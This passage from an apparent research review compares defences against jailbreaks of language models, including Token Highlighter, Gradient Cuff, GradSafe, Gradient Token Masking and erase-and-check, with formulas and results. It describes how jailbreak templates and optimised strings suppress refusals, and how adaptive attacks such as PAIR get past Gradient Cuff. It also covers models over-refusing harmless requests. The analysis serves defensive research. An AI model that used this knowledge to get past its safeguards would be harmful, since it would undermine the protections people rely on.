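| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 87.4% | 87.1% |

On average, Token Highlighter stopped about half of these jailbreaks with almost no loss of quality. The researchers tuned it to roughly match the success rate of their new method, Attention Sharpening, so it could probably have stopped more with a greater loss of quality. Attention Sharpening averaged 51%, compared with 48% for Token Highlighter, and had a slightly lower win rate.

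*Attention Slipping* also suggests why soft removal works. As an attack develops, the model pays less attention to the harmful request. On Gemma 2, the median attention on the request, relative to its level without any added text, fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. Stronger settings of Token Highlighter raised this attention and lowered the attack success rate, but altering the prompt could have caused both changes independently. Attention Sharpening is somewhat better evidence of a causal link, since it changes the attention weights directly and also reduces successful attacks. But the researchers note that it might work by concentrating attention on the added text, so that the model misses the harmful request.

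### Detecting a jailbreak from its refusal rate

A model that samples its words may refuse a jailbreak on one run and answer it on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use this variation to detect jailbreaks. They define the refusal loss as

$$\phi(x) = 1 - p(\text{refusal} \mid x)$$

so it is close to 1 for a prompt that the model nearly always answers. The software estimates it by generating ten responses and looking for phrases typical of refusals. If the estimate, $f(x)$, is below 0.5, Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt.

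The remaining prompts go through a second check, which estimates how steeply the refusal loss changes. The software adds the same small random vector to every token's embedding and generates ten more responses. It does this for $P = 10$ random vectors $u_i$ and computes

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the change, 0.02 in the main experiments. Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt if the norm of $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using harmless prompts. The method requires up to 110 responses per prompt. It needs no backpropagation, because it estimates the gradient by perturbation, but it does need a way to alter the embeddings.

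| Model | Checks | Jailbreaks rejected | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal rate only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal rate and gradient norm | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | Refusal rate only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Refusal rate and gradient norm | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The gradient check helps, but it may measure more than sensitivity. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time. Two sets of ten responses will often differ by two refusals by chance, and dividing this 0.2 difference in refusal rate by 0.02 gives 10. A harmless prompt that the model always answers produces no such noise. The check may therefore partly detect prompts that the model refuses inconsistently. This is useful for detection, but it is weaker evidence that small changes to the prompt matter.

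An attacker who knows about the defence can also weaken it. When Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR to Gradient Cuff, the share of jailbreaks rejected on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. *Snare* (2026) reports that 17% of transferred attacks on a Qwen model succeeded despite Gradient Cuff.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead detects jailbreaks from gradients with respect to the model's parameters. Like Token Highlighter, it pairs each prompt with a compliant reply. On certain parameters, jailbreaks produce gradients that are similar to each other and different from those of safe prompts. Applied to Llama 2 without further training, GradSafe detected unsafe prompts better than Llama Guard, a model trained for the purpose.

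Neither detector identifies which words are responsible. Gradient Cuff shifts every token's embedding by the same vector, and GradSafe computes gradients with respect to the model's parameters rather than parts of the prompt.

### Reading the highlighted words

Wei and colleagues use Token Highlighter in their toolkit, ICX360, to score a three-sentence jailbreak prompt. IBM's tutorial for the toolkit, *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, scores the same prompt on Qwen2.5-7B.

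| What the sentence does | Score in the ICX360 paper | Score in the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how to teach recruits to cause physical harm to attackers | 0.190 | 0.318 |
| Casts the model as a warrior who trains recruits | 0.152 | 0.208 |
| Sets the task of teaching self-defence | 0.136 | 0.183 |

Both times, the ranking correctly puts the sentence with the harmful request first. Length doesn't explain this, since the sentences all have 15 to 18 words. But the margins are small. In the paper, the top score is only 1.25 times the second and 1.4 times the third.

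A harmless prompt would also have a highest-scoring sentence, often the one that asks the question, because a reply that offers help depends on a request. The ranking alone is therefore not evidence of a jailbreak. It also doesn't show that the top sentence overcame the model's safeguards, since the role and the training task could have done that.

The way the software combines token scores may also affect the margins. In a different prompt in the tutorial, every word in one phrase scores above 2, but the phrase scores 1.06, so the phrase score can't be an average of the word scores. The setting's name, "mean_norm", suggests that the software averages the gradients before taking the norm. Gradients that point in different directions would then partly cancel, which would obscure a strong word's influence in the score of a long sentence.

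Word scores were more revealing on this second prompt, which ends in a computer-optimised string. The five highest-scoring words all came from that string, while "physical" and "harm" scored lowest. In Hu and colleagues' examples of the same kind of attack, all the highlighted tokens also came from the added string. When they applied Token Highlighter to harmless prompts and to harmful requests without added text, it mostly highlighted question words, "please" and punctuation.

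### What a fixed reply can miss

The affirmation loss measures how readily a model agrees to help, which is only indirectly related to harm. A model may agree at first and then refuse, or comply without first agreeing. In either case, the highlighted words may have little to do with the rest of the answer.

Hu and colleagues tried three agreeing openings on Vicuna and found attack success rates between 14.2% and 14.5%, so the exact wording hardly matters. This test doesn't cover jailbreaks that succeed without an agreeing opening.

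The signal may also be concentrated at the start of the response. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) describes a detector that puts an instruction to answer affirmatively before the prompt. Jailbreaks and harmless prompts differed more in the instruction's influence on the first output token than in its average influence on the first five or ten tokens. A score for a whole fixed sentence could dilute this difference.

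But relying on the first token has its own weakness. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies it in models that read both images and text, under attacks where small changes to an image make the model produce a response the attacker chose. The model converts the image into tokens with embeddings, so a gradient method can score them like words. If the attacker's response begins with the same word as the normal one, the gradient of that word's probability mostly reflects what would have led the model to write it without the attack.

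Their May 2026 method, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), uses a hidden state instead of an output probability. If $h_1$ is the model's last hidden state when it predicts the first output token, and $e_j$ is the embedding of image token $j$, the score is

$$s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2\big\|_2$$

GTM replaces the highest-scoring 5% of image tokens with zeros before the model answers. Against one set of attacks, this cut the success rate from 90.5% to zero on Qwen2-VL and from over 99% to less than 2% on two other models. The average response time rose from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

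Those results don't show how much the hidden state contributed. A separate test compared it with the gradient of the first token's probability:

| First word of the attacker's response | Attack success, first-token probability | Attack success, hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the normal response | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| Same as the normal response | 30.91% | 24.55% |

The hidden state helped only when the first words matched, and almost a quarter of those attacks still succeeded. The percentages are consistent with a test of 110 cases, which would make the gap seven attacks. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare GTM with the gradient of a whole fixed reply, so the result doesn't show that hidden states would improve Token Highlighter. GTM's score measures changes in the length of the hidden state, so a token that changes only the state's direction scores zero, even if that leads to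 a different answer.

Other studies of hidden states suggest that a single score per word misses part of what happens in a jailbreak, because it measures only the word's net effect on one reply. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) examined two groups of attention heads involved in safety. The words of the harmful request affected both groups similarly, but the words of the attack template strongly suppressed one group and activated the other.

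*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the smallest changes to hidden states that would make the model refuse again. In the middle layers, these changes were often at punctuation and at the tokens after the user's instruction. The hidden state at a full stop also contains information from earlier words, so this result doesn't mean that attackers use punctuation to persuade the model.

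### What deletion could add

Deleting words would give scores whose sign shows whether the words make the agreeing reply more or less likely. Suppose the reply has a log-probability of −2 for a full jailbreak prompt, −9 without the fictional scenario and −1 without the words that name the harm. Leave-one-out gives the scenario a score of 7 and the harmful words a score of −1, so the defender knows to weaken the scenario. Both could have large gradient norms, which don't show the direction of the effect.

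Deletion can be fast when the prompt is short. Scoring the three sentences in the ICX360 example takes four forward passes, while a gradient score takes about as long as five, according to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' timings. The gradient method is much faster for scoring every word of a long prompt. Deletion also works when the user can see only the model's text output, since they just have to check whether the model now refuses.

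Some defences use deletion to detect jailbreaks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduces erase-and-check, which deletes different parts of the prompt, runs a safety filter on what remains, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. The paper also includes GradEC, a shortcut for this perturbation method that uses the filter's gradients to choose what to erase instead of trying every option. These gradients reflect what influences the safety filter's decision, not what influences the model that writes the answer.

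Checking more versions of a prompt raises the chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, checking 30 versions would reject 45% of harmless prompts. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, *SoK* (2026) found that erase-and-check refused 46.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 10.0% for SmoothLLM and 8.0% with no defence.

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, get word scores from defences that already run the model on many random parts of a prompt and take a vote on whether it is harmful. For a prompt of $d$ words, the score of word $i$ is

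$$a_i = \frac{1}{d}\, p(\text{a random part gets the winning label} \mid \text{it contains word } i)$$

In a ten-word prompt, a word scores 0.08 if 80% of the parts containing it are labeled "harmful", and 0.05 if 50% are. Reusing the votes adds about 0.03 seconds. But when the verdict is "harmful", the scores point to the words that led to it, which may be the request itself. Token Highlighter is meant to find words that affect how likely the model is to help.

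Hu and colleagues compared Token Highlighter's choice of words only with random choices, so it remains unclear whether leave-one-out would choose better ones. The closest work that uses both perturbation-based and gradient-based methods is *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which studies the opposite mistake, where a model refuses a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. It uses SHAP, feature ablation and integrated gradients to look for such words. Its benchmark labels words that *may* trigger a refusal, so agreement with the labels doesn't prove that a word caused a refusal.

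They then told four Llama models to ignore the words, rephrased the prompts, or redirected the models' attention. These changes made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, but Yuan and colleagues warn that the changes can also weaken the models' protection against harmful ones.
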